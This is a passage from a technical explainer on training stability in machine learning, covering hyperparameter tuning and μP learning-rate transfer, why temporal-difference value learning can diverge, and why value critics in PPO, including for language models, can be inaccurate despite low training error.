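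A few hyperparameters usually have most of the influence. For VQ-BeT, the top three of twelve together accounted for a median of 74.5% of it. The top three aren't the same everywhere. The learning rate mattered most for ACT overall, but in several tasks the number of actions it carries out before predicting again mattered more.

Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A search can therefore separate good settings from bad ones with few seeds, but which good setting scores best depends largely on luck. Omi and colleagues avoid some of the bias this luck introduces by reporting the average score of the top quarter of settings instead of the single best score.

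In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a team can find a good setting for its own method well before it can tell which method is best.

To see how well settings carry over, Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of trials from each of many tasks and used the median value of every hyperparameter as a new default. They tested these defaults with six algorithms on 25 tasks that had played no part in choosing them. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average of the recorded behaviour, and each figure is the mean of the middle half of the scores:

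| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaults of an existing software library | 0.47 |
| Medians from other tasks | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on each task | 0.93 |

Borrowed settings therefore gave about half of the benefit of full tuning, without further tuning on the new task. Using one setting everywhere loses the other half, and this is the kind of loss that Adkins and colleagues measure.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

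Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat 200 times, or even 25. Developers instead tune a small model and apply the result to the large one, but with ordinary scaling, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider.

A hidden unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. On a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ is xⱼ times a factor shared by all the unit's weights. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, η, in the direction that lowers the loss, so all n changes push y the same way. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, y changes by about η·n. At η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 for a width of 256 and 4.1 for a width of 4,096. With starting weights of variance 1/n, y has a typical size of 1, so the first step in the wider network changes y by about four times its typical starting size. Dividing η by 16 reduces that change to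 about 0.26, the same as in the narrower network.

The same division is wrong for other parts of the network. The embedding layer looks up a stored vector for each token rather than summing over n inputs, so a step of size η changes each output by η at any width. Dividing the whole network's learning rate by 16 therefore needlessly makes the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each part of the network its own rule. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it in 2021. It requires that neither the size of a layer's outputs nor the size of their changes during training depends on the width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, set out its rules for AdamW beside the standard ones. For a network that becomes 16 times wider, they amount to this:

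| Part | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged | ÷ 16 | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |
| Output layer | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |
| Normalisation gains | – | – | ÷ 16 | unchanged |

The standard column already includes the correction that the hidden layers need. μP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the number of components in a query or key. The dot product of two unrelated vectors grows like √d, but training aligns queries with keys, and the dot product of aligned vectors grows like d. With these rules, developers can tune the base learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

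### Where the transfer holds and where it fails

Recent tests mostly confirm that μP keeps the best learning rate steady across widths. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found this for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *DistP* (2026) found it for training in which several machines update their own copies of a model and occasionally average them. The best rate under standard scaling shifted with width.

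To find which differences between the standard scheme and μP matter, Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of four changes: the embedding layer's learning rate, the output layer's starting variance, the learning rate for the gains and the attention scale. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate alone made the standard scheme transfer almost as well as μP. Lowering it within μP made training unstable again. So training can become unstable because one layer learns too slowly, although the usual cause is steps that are too long.

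This result also shows that the theory behind μP doesn't fully explain its success. The derivation assumes that the width goes to infinity while the number of steps and the data stay fixed, but real runs take far more steps than their networks are wide. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the derivation also assumes perfect alignment between weight changes and inputs, which real training never reaches. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) cites a proof by Soufiane Hayou that the best learning rate converges as the width grows, but the proof covers only linear networks trained on exact gradients. Convergence alone doesn't ensure useful transfer, because the best rate may approach its limit too slowly to be found by tuning a small network.

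Transfer is less reliable when something other than width changes:

- **Training length.** In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, the best peak rate fell as runs got longer, roughly with the cube root of their length. A run eight times as long then needs half the rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites work in which μP's transfer held mainly early in training and lasted longer only with adjusted weight decay.
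- **Depth.** Researchers disagree about this, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026). *DistP* found that its scheme transferred across the depths it tested. The standard scheme roughly did too, though its developers expect it to fail in deeper networks.
- **Architecture.** The normalised transformer nGPT showed no transfer until the developers of a modified version, νGPT, changed its scaling rules.
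- **Other hyperparameters.** *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) used μP for networks that approximate calculations in particle physics. The transferred learning rate became unstable in large networks, and the method couldn't set the strength of regularisation at all.

Developers can also fit a formula to the best learning rates of several small models and extrapolate to larger ones. The K2 Team did this for the models in *K2-Horizon*. Four of them, with 3.7 billion to 36 billion weights, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves were nearly identical after rescaling. Kalra and Barkeshli warn that such a formula may not hold outside the range of models used to fit it.

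### What theory guarantees about a tuned step size

Learning theory offers a guarantee for tuning, under stated assumptions. In the setup Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden gave in 2016, each task consists of a starting point and a loss function, and the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They measure a learning rate on a task by the number of steps gradient descent takes until the gradient's length falls below a threshold, capped at H. The tuner tries the candidate rates on a sample of tasks and keeps the one with the lowest average number of steps.

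The danger is the selection bias described above, since the winner may only have been lucky on the sample. Gupta and Roughgarden ruled this out for convex, smooth losses on which every step makes guaranteed progress. Sharma (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules*, extended the result to losses made of polynomial pieces, which include the squared error of a ReLU network. With high probability, the average cost on the sample is within ε steps of the true average for every learning rate at once, if the number of tasks is of the order of

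H³/ε²

times a factor that depends on the network and grows slowly with its number of units. Sharma also covers networks with sigmoid or tanh units, but the number of tasks then grows like H⁴/ε².

A tiny change in the learning rate η can completely change the outcome, and the proof has to account for this. For a single polynomial loss of degree Δ, the weights after a fixed number of steps are a polynomial in η. The cost is therefore constant on intervals of learning rates, and the number of intervals is at most of the order of Δᴴ. With Δ = 4 and H = 100, that is about 10⁶⁰. But the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of this count, which is about 139, so the border between success and failure can be extremely irregular without making the average over tasks hard to estimate.

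The theorem does not guarantee that training with the chosen learning rate will converge. A run that never converges is given the worst possible score, H, so the theorem still holds if every learning rate fails on every task. Even when a run reaches a small gradient, it may have stopped at a bad stationary point, although Sharma proves a similar bound for tuning the validation loss of the final network. The guarantee also requires a large sample of tasks. For H = 1,000 and ε = 100, H³/ε² is 100,000 tasks, before including constants and a factor that depends on the network.

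The theorem also concerns a single learning rate for all tasks from the source, so it doesn't remove the performance lost by using one rate for them all. It applies only to new tasks from that source, so it doesn't cover tuning small models and then training one large model, which is a different kind of task.

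## Why value learning can diverge

In ordinary training, the loss function stays fixed as the weights change, so a small enough learning rate usually keeps training stable. A value network in reinforcement learning trains towards targets computed partly from its own estimates, so the targets change with its weights. Its estimates can therefore grow without limit, however small the learning rate.

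### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a value estimate after every step the agent takes. Suppose the agent has moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. The TD error compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

When the values are stored in a table, the update adds η·δ to V(s). In the two-state example at the start, state B earns 2 at every step and leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9. If V(B) starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first update raises V(B) to 0.2 and the second raises it to 0.398. Each update removes 1% of the remaining distance to the true value of 20.

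Bootstrapping means using one estimate as part of the target for another. It lets the agent learn before an episode ends, and it avoids the noise that comes from adding many random rewards.

Q-learning does the same for action values, moving Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest estimate among the actions in s′. The estimates therefore describe a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, even though the agent has to try other actions while collecting data.

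A network has shared weights instead of table entries, so the update becomes

w ← w + η·δ·∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) lists how fast the estimate for s changes with each weight. This resembles gradient descent on δ², but it treats the target as a constant although the target depends on the same weights.

In general, this update isn't gradient descent on any other loss either. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, all rewards are zero, and a table stores the value estimates V₁ and V₂. If the two states get equally many updates, TD learning changes V₁ in proportion to γV₂ − V₁ and V₂ in proportion to γV₂ − V₂. If these two expressions formed the negative gradient of some loss, the derivative of the first with respect to V₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to V₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But these derivatives are γ and 0. The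 descent lemma therefore doesn't apply, and convergence needs a different proof.

Such a proof exists for tables. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation defines a contraction: applying its right-hand side to two different value functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Q-learning then converges to the true values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

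### Two states and one weight

The guarantee no longer holds when the states share weights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows this with the same two states and a single weight w. The estimates are V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, and γ is 0.99. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

For an update on state 1, the target is 0.99·2w = 1.98w and the estimate is w. The TD error is 0.98w, so w grows by 0.98ηw. The update moves V(1) towards its target but raises the target by almost twice as much.

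For an update on state 2, the target is again 1.98w but the estimate is 2w. The error is −0.02w and the estimate's slope is 2, so w changes by only −0.04ηw.

If 99% of the updates are on state 1, the average change is (0.99·0.98 − 0.01·0.04)·ηw, or about 0.97ηw. Each step therefore multiplies the weight by about 1 + 0.97η. With η = 0.1 and other proportions of updates, the weight changes as follows:

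| Share of updates on state 1 | Average factor per step | Weight after 50 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.097 | 102 |
| 50% | 1.047 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1.006 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| 0% | 0.996 | 0.82 |

An agent that follows these transitions leaves state 1 after one step and then stays in state 2 forever. If each state is updated as often as the agent visits it, the share of updates on state 2 approaches 100%, as in the bottom row, where the weight shrinks to zero. The weight grows if more than about 3.9% of the updates are on state 1.

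A lower learning rate only delays the growth. At η = 0.01, the weight takes about 480 steps instead of 50 to grow a hundredfold. By contrast, a low enough learning rate does prevent the divergence caused by steps that are too long for the curvature of a loss.

Kang proves that the updates are stable for any linear estimate (a weighted sum of fixed features) if states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. The proof measures the distance between two value functions by their squared difference, averaged over states with these weights. Following the policy for one more step leaves the weights unchanged, so averaging over the next states can't increase the distance, and discounting shrinks it by the factor γ. Fitting the linear estimate to the resulting targets can't increase it either.

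When all the weight is on state 2, the targets in the example are 0.99 times as far from the true values as the estimates are, but when 99% of the weight is on state 1, the targets are 1.95 times as far.

### Taking away one ingredient

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, which makes states share weights; bootstrapping; and off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one whose values the network is learning. The two-state example contains all three. Removing any one of them gives some guarantee, though each guarantee has limits.

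Without function approximation, every state has its own table entry, and discounted TD learning converges even on off-policy data, provided the data cover every state and every action the policy might take. The discount matters to this result. In *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, Antrobius and Zhang (2026) study agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Differential TD learning estimates the average reward alongside the values, and a separate setting controls how fast that estimate changes relative to the values.

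Antrobius and Zhang construct a table with 25 states for which the averaged updates are stable if this setting is below 1/550 or above 3/550, but unstable in between. At 2/550, the value estimates oscillated and grew in all ten of their runs, although every reward was zero. Tying each state's learning rate to its number of visits restores convergence. They proved that the averaged updates are unstable, but whether the random updates diverge with probability 1 is still open.

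Without bootstrapping, the network trains on returns, the total rewards that the agent actually received. In the two-state example these are all zero, so an update on state 1 changes w by −ηw and one on state 2 changes it by −4ηw. With a small learning rate, w shrinks toward zero however often each state is updated. The targets no longer depend on the weights, so this is ordinary training on a fixed loss, with the same guarantees and limitations. However, returns are noisy, especially when the data come from another policy and the returns need reweighting to correct for that.

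A compromise is to add up n rewards before bootstrapping, so that the target multiplies the next estimate by γⁿ instead of γ. In the two-state example, using ten steps lowers the target for state 1 from 1.98w to 1.81w, but it takes 69 steps to bring it below w.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in the 1990s that TD learning with linear estimates converges for a fixed policy if the data come from that policy and the learning rates decrease suitably. The estimates may still converge to the wrong values if the features can't represent the right ones. The proof doesn't easily extend to Q-learning, because the policy being learned about differs from the one used to explore and changes as the estimates change.

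### Baird's counterexample and a spiral

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that value learning can diverge even with enough weights to represent every state's value. The two-state example had only one weight, which can't store two separate values. The usual version of Baird's counterexample has seven states, no rewards and eight weights, which are enough to represent any seven values. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. The policy being evaluated always moves to state 7, but all seven states are updated equally often.

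If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the estimate is 12 for state 7 and 3 for each of the other six states. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the first average update raises the six lower estimates to 3.13 and the estimate for state 7 to 12.15. The lower estimates move towards their target, but the target rises faster because it depends twice as strongly on the shared weight w₈. The weights eventually grow without bound.

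Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found that nonlinear estimates can diverge on data from the policy itself. Their example has three states in a ring and no rewards. At each step, the agent stays or moves to the next state with equal probability. A single parameter θ determines all three estimates. If we plot the estimates as a point in three-dimensional space, the point spirals slowly outward around the origin as θ increases.

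The TD targets form another point, less than half as far from the origin and 60° further around. Changing θ can only move the estimates along the spiral, not directly towards the targets. Moving forwards brings the estimates closer to the current targets, so θ increases, and the targets then move forwards too. The estimates therefore grow forever, although all the true values are zero. No standard network computes this artificial spiral, but it shows that on-policy data can't guarantee convergence for every nonlinear function.

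### When deep Q-networks diverged

DQN learned to play many Atari games even though it combines all three ingredients. It trains on old transitions stored in a replay buffer, so its data come from a mixture of past policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how often such networks diverged. They trained 336 variants on each of 57 Atari games, with three seeds per variant and about 20 million frames per run.

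The rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues counted a run as "soft divergence" if an estimate exceeded that bound. This happened often, and some estimates exceeded a million. But no run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, and the estimates typically came back below 100.

A similar recovery occurs in the two-state example if the estimates are w·(1 + u) and w·(2 + u) and TD learning adjusts both w and u. The values first grow and then fall to zero. Adding the adjustable number u can therefore turn divergence into a temporary rise, at least in this case.

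For plain Q-learning, 61% of all runs had impossible estimates. The rate depended on each of the three ingredients:

| What they varied | Share of runs with impossible estimates |
|---|---|
| Steps before bootstrapping | 94% with 1 step, 21% with 10 |
| Choice of stored transitions | 52% when uniform, 77% with strong prioritisation |
| Size of the network | 53% for small networks, 67% for larger ones |

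Prioritisation replays transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy itself would produce. The result for network size contradicted the hypothesis that a larger network would behave more like a lookup table, but larger networks played better.

The way the target was computed also affected how often runs produced impossible value estimates. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate the value of the next state. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it. About 10% of runs had impossible estimates when a slowly updated copy of the network evaluated the action, compared with 33% when the copy chose the action and the network in training evaluated it. Correcting the overestimation made this problem less common, and evaluating with the separate copy reduced it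 further.

Runs with impossible estimates usually played worse. Some plain Q-learning runs still played fairly well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The networks were small by current standards, so the percentages describe the DQN variants of 2018 rather than newer methods.

### Target networks

The slowly updated copy is called a target network. DQN calculates its targets with this copy, so the targets stay fixed while the main network trains. In the Atari experiments, the program replaced the copy with the current network every 2,500 agent steps. Ly, Dazeley and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Merge DQN*, contrast this with the gradual update common in methods that train a policy and a value network together:

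w⁻ ← (1 − τ)·w⁻ + τ·w

where w⁻ stands for the copy's weights and τ is a small number.

In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. Suppose 99% of the data comes from state 1 and training fits w completely to the fixed targets before each copy. The best fit is then w = 1.94·w⁻, so each copy almost doubles the weight, and seven copies increase it a hundredfold. If all the data comes from state 2, the factor is 0.99 and the weight shrinks.

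Kang proves that TD learning with linear estimates becomes fitted value iteration, which solves one regression problem after another, if each fit is completed before the target network is updated. A target network can make the estimates change more steadily, but it doesn't change where they would settle. If repeated fitting isn't a contraction, they may never settle. With neural networks, each fit may also have several local minima, so the proof for linear estimates doesn't apply to them.

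A penalty on large weights can restore stability. Adding λw² to the squared error in the example changes the factor per copy from 2.00/1.03 to 2.00/(1.03 + λ), which is below 1 if λ is greater than about 0.97. In 2021, Shangtong Zhang and colleagues proved that linear estimates converge with such a penalty, a target network and an update that keeps the weights within fixed bounds. But the penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, which is harmless in the example only because the true values are zero.

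### Normalisation

In the two-state example, the weight grows because state 2 has a larger feature than state 1. If both features were 1, the target would be 0.99w for both states and the weight would shrink however often each state was updated. Layer normalisation gives the hidden features of different states a similar size.

Giving every state a coefficient vector of the same length doesn't guarantee convergence. In Baird's counterexample, all of these vectors have length √5, and the weights still diverge.

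PQN, which Matteo Gallici and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses layer normalisation instead of a target network and has no replay buffer. According to Ly and colleagues, it also relies on regularisation and on collecting data from many copies of the environment in parallel. Gallici and colleagues' convergence proof requires sufficiently wide layers and a penalty on large weights, so normalising an arbitrary network doesn't guarantee stability.

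Ly and colleagues kept the target network but changed how it is updated. Their method stores several recent copies of the main network and averages them weight by weight, giving more influence to weights that strongly affect the current value estimates. They trained it on Atari games for 10 million steps with four seeds, and it came first in more games than any other method they tested. They report that it outperformed DQN, Averaged DQN and PQN, but they don't claim in their abstract that it outperformed DQN with layer normalisation. The original DQN in this comparison also lacked normalisation and used a different activation function, so comparing its scores with the new method's doesn't isolate the effect of the new target network. The evidence comes from games, and the paper offers no convergence proof.

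### Methods that correct the update

Gradient-corrected methods replace the TD update with gradient descent on an actual loss function. The most obvious choice is the squared TD error. Kang shows that when the next state is random, the average of this loss includes the variance of the next state's estimated value, so minimising it pushes the estimates for possible next states together even if their true values differ.

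Sutton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 and 2009 by minimising the square of the average TD update, with suitable scaling. In the two-state example, the average update per unit of learning rate is 0.97w and the mean squared feature is 1.03, which gives the loss

(0.97w)²/1.03 ≈ 0.91w²

Its minimum is at w = 0. The corrected update changes w by −0.91ηw on average, so with η = 0.1, w falls to less than 1% of its initial value after 50 steps. Ordinary TD learning on the same data increases w a hundredfold.

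The slope of this loss is a product of averages, which a single transition can't estimate without bias, so the methods train a second set of weights to estimate one of the factors. The original proofs assume linear estimates, features that don't duplicate one another, a fixed target policy, independently drawn transitions that cover its actions, and suitably decreasing learning rates. Hamid Maei and colleagues extended the approach to smooth nonlinear functions in 2009, but proved convergence only to a stationary point in that case. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that such methods hadn't been widely adopted.

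Another approach, emphatic TD learning, keeps the ordinary update but emphasizes states that many other states lead to. In the example, this cuts state 1's effective share from 99% to about 1%, so the weight shrinks. The method's stability proof covers linear estimates, and the corrections can make individual updates very noisy.

Xinyu Liu, Zixuan Xie and Shangtong Zhang proved in 2025 that when unmodified Q-learning uses linear estimates, the mean square of its weights stays bounded. They assume that the agent collects its own data with a policy that favours actions with higher estimates, still tries every action, and adapts the strength of this preference to the size of the weights. The theorem does not cover the two-state example, whose updates come in fixed proportions that no policy would produce. Even where the theorem applies, the weights may keep changing forever.

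### Loss of plasticity

Value estimates that stay bounded can still be inaccurate if the network loses its ability to learn. In reinforcement learning, the targets change whenever the policy or the value estimates change. Training for a long time on changing targets can make the network worse at fitting new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network performs worse on old tasks after learning new ones.

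One cause is that hidden ReLU units become inactive on every input during training and, like units that start dead, usually can't recover. If each change of targets permanently disabled one in a thousand of the units still active, 86% would be inactive after 2,000 changes. Another cause is that the weights grow, so a step of the same length changes the network relatively less.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues measured the effect with image classification, where the targets are easy to control. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. The network kept its hidden weights from one task to the next. It classified 89% of the test photographs correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. Every task was new, so forgetting can't explain the decline. When the researchers kept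 reinitialising a small share of the least useful hidden units, the network remained able to learn.

The experiment used correct labels rather than bootstrapped targets, so it doesn't measure how many failures in reinforcement learning come from lost plasticity. Ly and colleagues cite related findings for value networks, including inactive units and agents that respond less to new experience because early experience shaped them too strongly. Periodically resetting part of the network can restore its ability to learn, but may also erase useful value estimates.

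## Why a value network that has settled can still be wrong

A value network's estimates can stop changing and closely match their training targets while remaining far from the true values. The gap between an estimate and the true value is the value error. In most tasks nobody knows the true values, so people can't measure the value error, but they can measure the Bellman error. This is the difference between the estimate for a state and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If the Bellman error is zero in every state that the policy can reach, the estimates are exactly right, but a small Bellman error guarantees much less.

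### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

Write Δ(s) for the value error in state s and ε(s) for the Bellman error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they drop out of the difference and leave

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ · (average of Δ(s′))

Errors in successive states can cancel in the Bellman error. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the value estimate is 100 too high in every state. The Bellman error is then 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that the agent alternates between two states, and the estimate is 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other. The Bellman errors are then 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 and −1.99. The estimates in the second case are off by a hundredth as much as in the first, but their Bellman errors are almost twice as large in magnitude.

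*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two cases are the most extreme possible. Over the states that the policy visits, the average size of the value error is between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the average size of the Bellman error. For γ = 0.99, the value error is on average between 0.503 and 100 times as large as the Bellman error.

An error of 100 in every action value would not mislead an agent that only compares actions, because it leaves their order unchanged. Estimates that are 100 too high in one region of the task and correct in another can mislead it. In that case the Bellman error is large only on transitions between the regions, which may be rare in the data.

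Missing data further weaken the connection between a low Bellman error and accurate values. Suppose all true values are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain a single transition, from state 1 to state 2 with no reward. Estimates of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 satisfy the Bellman equation on that transition, because 0.99 · 100 = 99, and so does any other pair in the same ratio. Data from a different policy usually lack some of the transitions needed to determine the true values, so infinitely many wrong value functions can have a Bellman error of zero on that data.

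Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots with a fixed, fully trained policy. One method minimised the squared Bellman error directly, changing both the estimate and its target. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, used a target network. The data came from the policy itself or from versions with added noise. For the humanoid robot, the results were as follows, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

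| Noise in the data | Direct: squared Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: squared Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

With the noisiest data, the direct method's Bellman error was thousands of times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots. The simulator and the policy were deterministic, so the direct method's known problem with random next states can't explain its larger value error.

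Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error and the value error were strongly correlated when they compared only networks trained by the same method, on data from the policy itself. A falling Bellman error is therefore some evidence of progress within one such method, but it can't show which of two methods has the more accurate estimates.

### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Q-learning has a further source of error because its targets use the highest estimate among the next state's actions. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average.

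Bootstrapping then passes this bias from state to state. Suppose all rewards are zero, every state has ten such actions, and the noise is fresh each time the program computes a target. If the estimates are too high by b on average, the targets are too high by 0.99 · (b + 1.54). The estimates stop rising when their average error equals that of the targets, at b ≈ 152. The average TD error is then zero, so it doesn't reveal the bias. Real networks average out part of the noise, which shrinks the bias in proportion.

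Double estimators, such as double Q-learning, prevent this upward bias if the estimates that choose the action and the estimates that evaluate it have independent noise. In this example, the second estimate of the chosen action then averages 0, so no bias builds up. When the actions differ in value, the double estimator is too low. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and the same noise, the correct answer is 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, and the double estimator averages 0.76 because it picks the better action 76% of the time.

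They also need the noise in the two sets to be independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the double estimator in the ten-action example still averages 0.9 · 1.54, or about 1.39. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a similar problem with language models. They trained two value networks from the same pre-trained model on the same data and averaged their estimates. The two networks behaved almost identically, so averaging corrected little. When each network trained on a different half of the responses to every prompt, their estimates differed, and the average guided the policy better.

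### A critic that fitted its targets

PPO trains one network to learn a policy and another, the critic, to estimate the value of the current policy. PPO doesn't take a maximum over actions, but the critic's estimates can still be far from the true values.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues compared value networks' predictions with their training targets and with the true values. On a simulated walking robot, the network's error was small relative to its targets, even in states held out from training. Its error was about 50% relative to the true values, which the researchers estimated from observed returns.

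The construction of the targets shows how both results can hold. PPO usually relies on generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's old estimates. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. At λ = 1 the target is the whole observed return, and at λ = 0 it is one reward plus the discounted old estimate for the next state. If the old estimates are too high by the same amount everywhere, the share of this error that remains in the targets is

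γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which are common choices, the share is 83%, so a critic that is 50 too high everywhere is only about 8 above its targets. Repeated fitting would remove the error if the policy stayed fixed, but the policy and its true values keep changing during training. Ilyas and colleagues didn't test whether this accounts for the 50%.

Even so, the critic was useful. PPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the return before it updates the policy, which reduces the noise in the gradient. Agents trained without subtracting any baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change the gradient on average, so a wrong estimate adds noise rather than a systematic error. Ilyas and colleagues found that the true values would have reduced the noise considerably more than the critic did.

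### Checking a language model's critic

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to solve problems. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The true value of an unfinished response is then the probability that the model will answer correctly from there. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model continue the same unfinished text many times and counting how often it succeeds. With 256 continuations, the standard error is at most about 0.03.

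Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, made this comparison for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. They measured the value of each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations from it, and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. The share of correct predictions started low and never rose above 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic picked the best step about as often as random choice would.

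The critic didn't look undertrained. Its explained variance, a standard measure of quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the paper's tasks. The formula is

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

A critic can have high explained variance without distinguishing one step from another. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts each problem's success rate, and never changes that prediction during a response, leaves 0.0475 of the 0.25 variance in outcomes unexplained, so its explained variance is 0.81.

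The measured errors also grew as responses went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, which lets the critic rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied. They then replaced the critic with averages over nine sampled continuations per step and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The modified method reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for a 1.1-billion-weight model and two-thirds of the time for the 7-billion-weight model, even though sampling made each update slower. This is strong evidence that the critic's errors had been limiting the policy's improvement.

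A benchmark suggests that a critic may learn little more than the difficulty of each problem. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained only a critic, and tested the critic on about 5,000 unfinished solutions. On data it had not seen, the critic had a mean error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that gave every token the average reward of all responses to the same problem. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations and had a standard error of up to 0.11, so both figures include measurement noise, which may hide a real difference.

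### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how the critic's predictions change during a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They measured the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations at each point. The true values often jumped or dropped sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The researchers call this value flattening and found it in correct and incorrect responses at several stages of training.

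They saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes to reach a goal. In this game, they could compare the critic's predictions with the true probability of reaching the goal from each cell. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

A critic that predicts the same value at every token assigns credit to the wrong tokens. Without discounting and with λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value just before that token. Suppose a response is certain to succeed until one wrong step makes success impossible. With true values, the wrong step gets an advantage of −1 and all the tokens after it get 0. If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, every token gets −0.5, including the correct ones before the mistake.

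*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost equally extreme real case. A false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the measured probability of success by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across the paper's test responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Measurement noise pushes this score towards 50% for any critic, because many of the true changes are tiny. A separate test with a fixed policy included only changes that exceeded the noise, and a standard critic still got 51.2% right.

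The redesigned critic in *TPPO* computes a contribution from each token and adds them up. It scored 53.9% on that test, so its predictions of direction were still close to chance. Training with it raised the average mathematics score by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain probably came from something other than predicting direction, such as more accurate overall levels.

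### Where the flattening comes from

In these runs λ is 1, so the critic trains on the final outcome R at every token, without bootstrapping. For a response with T tokens, let vₜ be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (v̄ − R) + (vₜ − v̄)

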